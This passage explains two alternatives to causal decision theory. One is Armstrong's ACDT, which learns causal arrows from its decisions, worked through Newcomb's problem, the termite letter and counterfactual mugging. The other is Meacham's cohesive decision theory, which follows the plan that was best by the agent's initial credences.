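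In Armstrong's *ACDT*, the agent learns its model from experience. Like a CDT agent, it cuts the arrows into its decision. It then considers adding arrows from the decision to anything else in the graph, works out which graph predicts best, and chooses based on the consequences in that graph. It does not distinguish between arrows that stand for backwards causation and arrows that stand for the presence of a predictor. After trying both choices in Newcomb's problem a few times, it should find that a graph with an arrow from its decision to the prediction predicts better, and take one box from then on.

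A rough calculation shows how fast this could be. Suppose one graph has such an arrow and a 99% accurate predictor, while in the other graph the box is full half the time whatever the agent does. One-boxing is worth $979,000 more in the first graph and $1,000 less in the second, so the agent takes one box once its credence in the arrow exceeds 1 in 980. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds of the arrow by 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. An agent that starts with a credence of one in a million would therefore take one box after seeing 11 correct predictions in a row.

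The agent has to try both choices, however, and the predictor has to foresee which one it will make in each trial. If the agent chooses by a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, the contents of the box won't match its choices, and it will learn that there is no causal arrow from its choice to the contents. An ordinary experimenter would prefer that result, because randomising is the standard way to separate causes from correlations.

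Armstrong describes the theory as an inelegant hack that is slow and clunky. It may need a lot of evidence to reject false arrows. For example, a truthful predictor sends a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the reader's house has termites, or the reader will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter. A CDT agent immediately refuses to pay because paying doesn't remove termites, but Armstrong's agent has to learn this. In counterfactual mugging, Armstrong's agent doesn't naturally pay unless the new arrows start from its policy or code instead of its act. It never sees the results of cooperating with agents beyond its reach, so it can't check for an arrow to them. Special prior beliefs would speed up the learning, but much of what LDT provides would then come from those beliefs.

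### Following the plan one would have made at the start

The philosopher Christopher Meacham changes the point from which the agent evaluates its plans. His *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) begins with Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's defence of standard decision theory. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one. Each slice is worth taking by itself, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses Eden. They argue that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. A causal decision theorist could say the same about a predictor who examines the agent before it has had a chance to rewrite itself. Meacham argues that this defence has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it.

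Under his alternative, cohesive decision theory, an agent finds the complete plan that had the highest expected utility by its initial credences, then performs the act that plan assigns to its present situation. The theory has an evidential and a causal version. The causal version's recommendations depend on what the agent imagines changing. If it imagines its whole life under a different plan, it takes one box from any predictor who examined it after its life began, without having to rewrite itself. It then resembles Son-of-CDT, except that the dividing moment is the start of the agent's life. If it imagines the plan taking effect only now, it still takes both boxes from a predictor who has already examined it, and pays in retro blackmail.

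Even with the moment moved back, the causal version ignores correlations older than the agent, such as those due to a person's genes or a program's earlier drafts. Rachel would also object to what it recommends in counterfactual mugging, where an agent that follows its original plan pays $100 after seeing the coin land tails, even though it knows the payment will bring it nothing. The agent also has to reconstruct its original credences, which may be hard even to define for a person who never had precise opinions about predictors.
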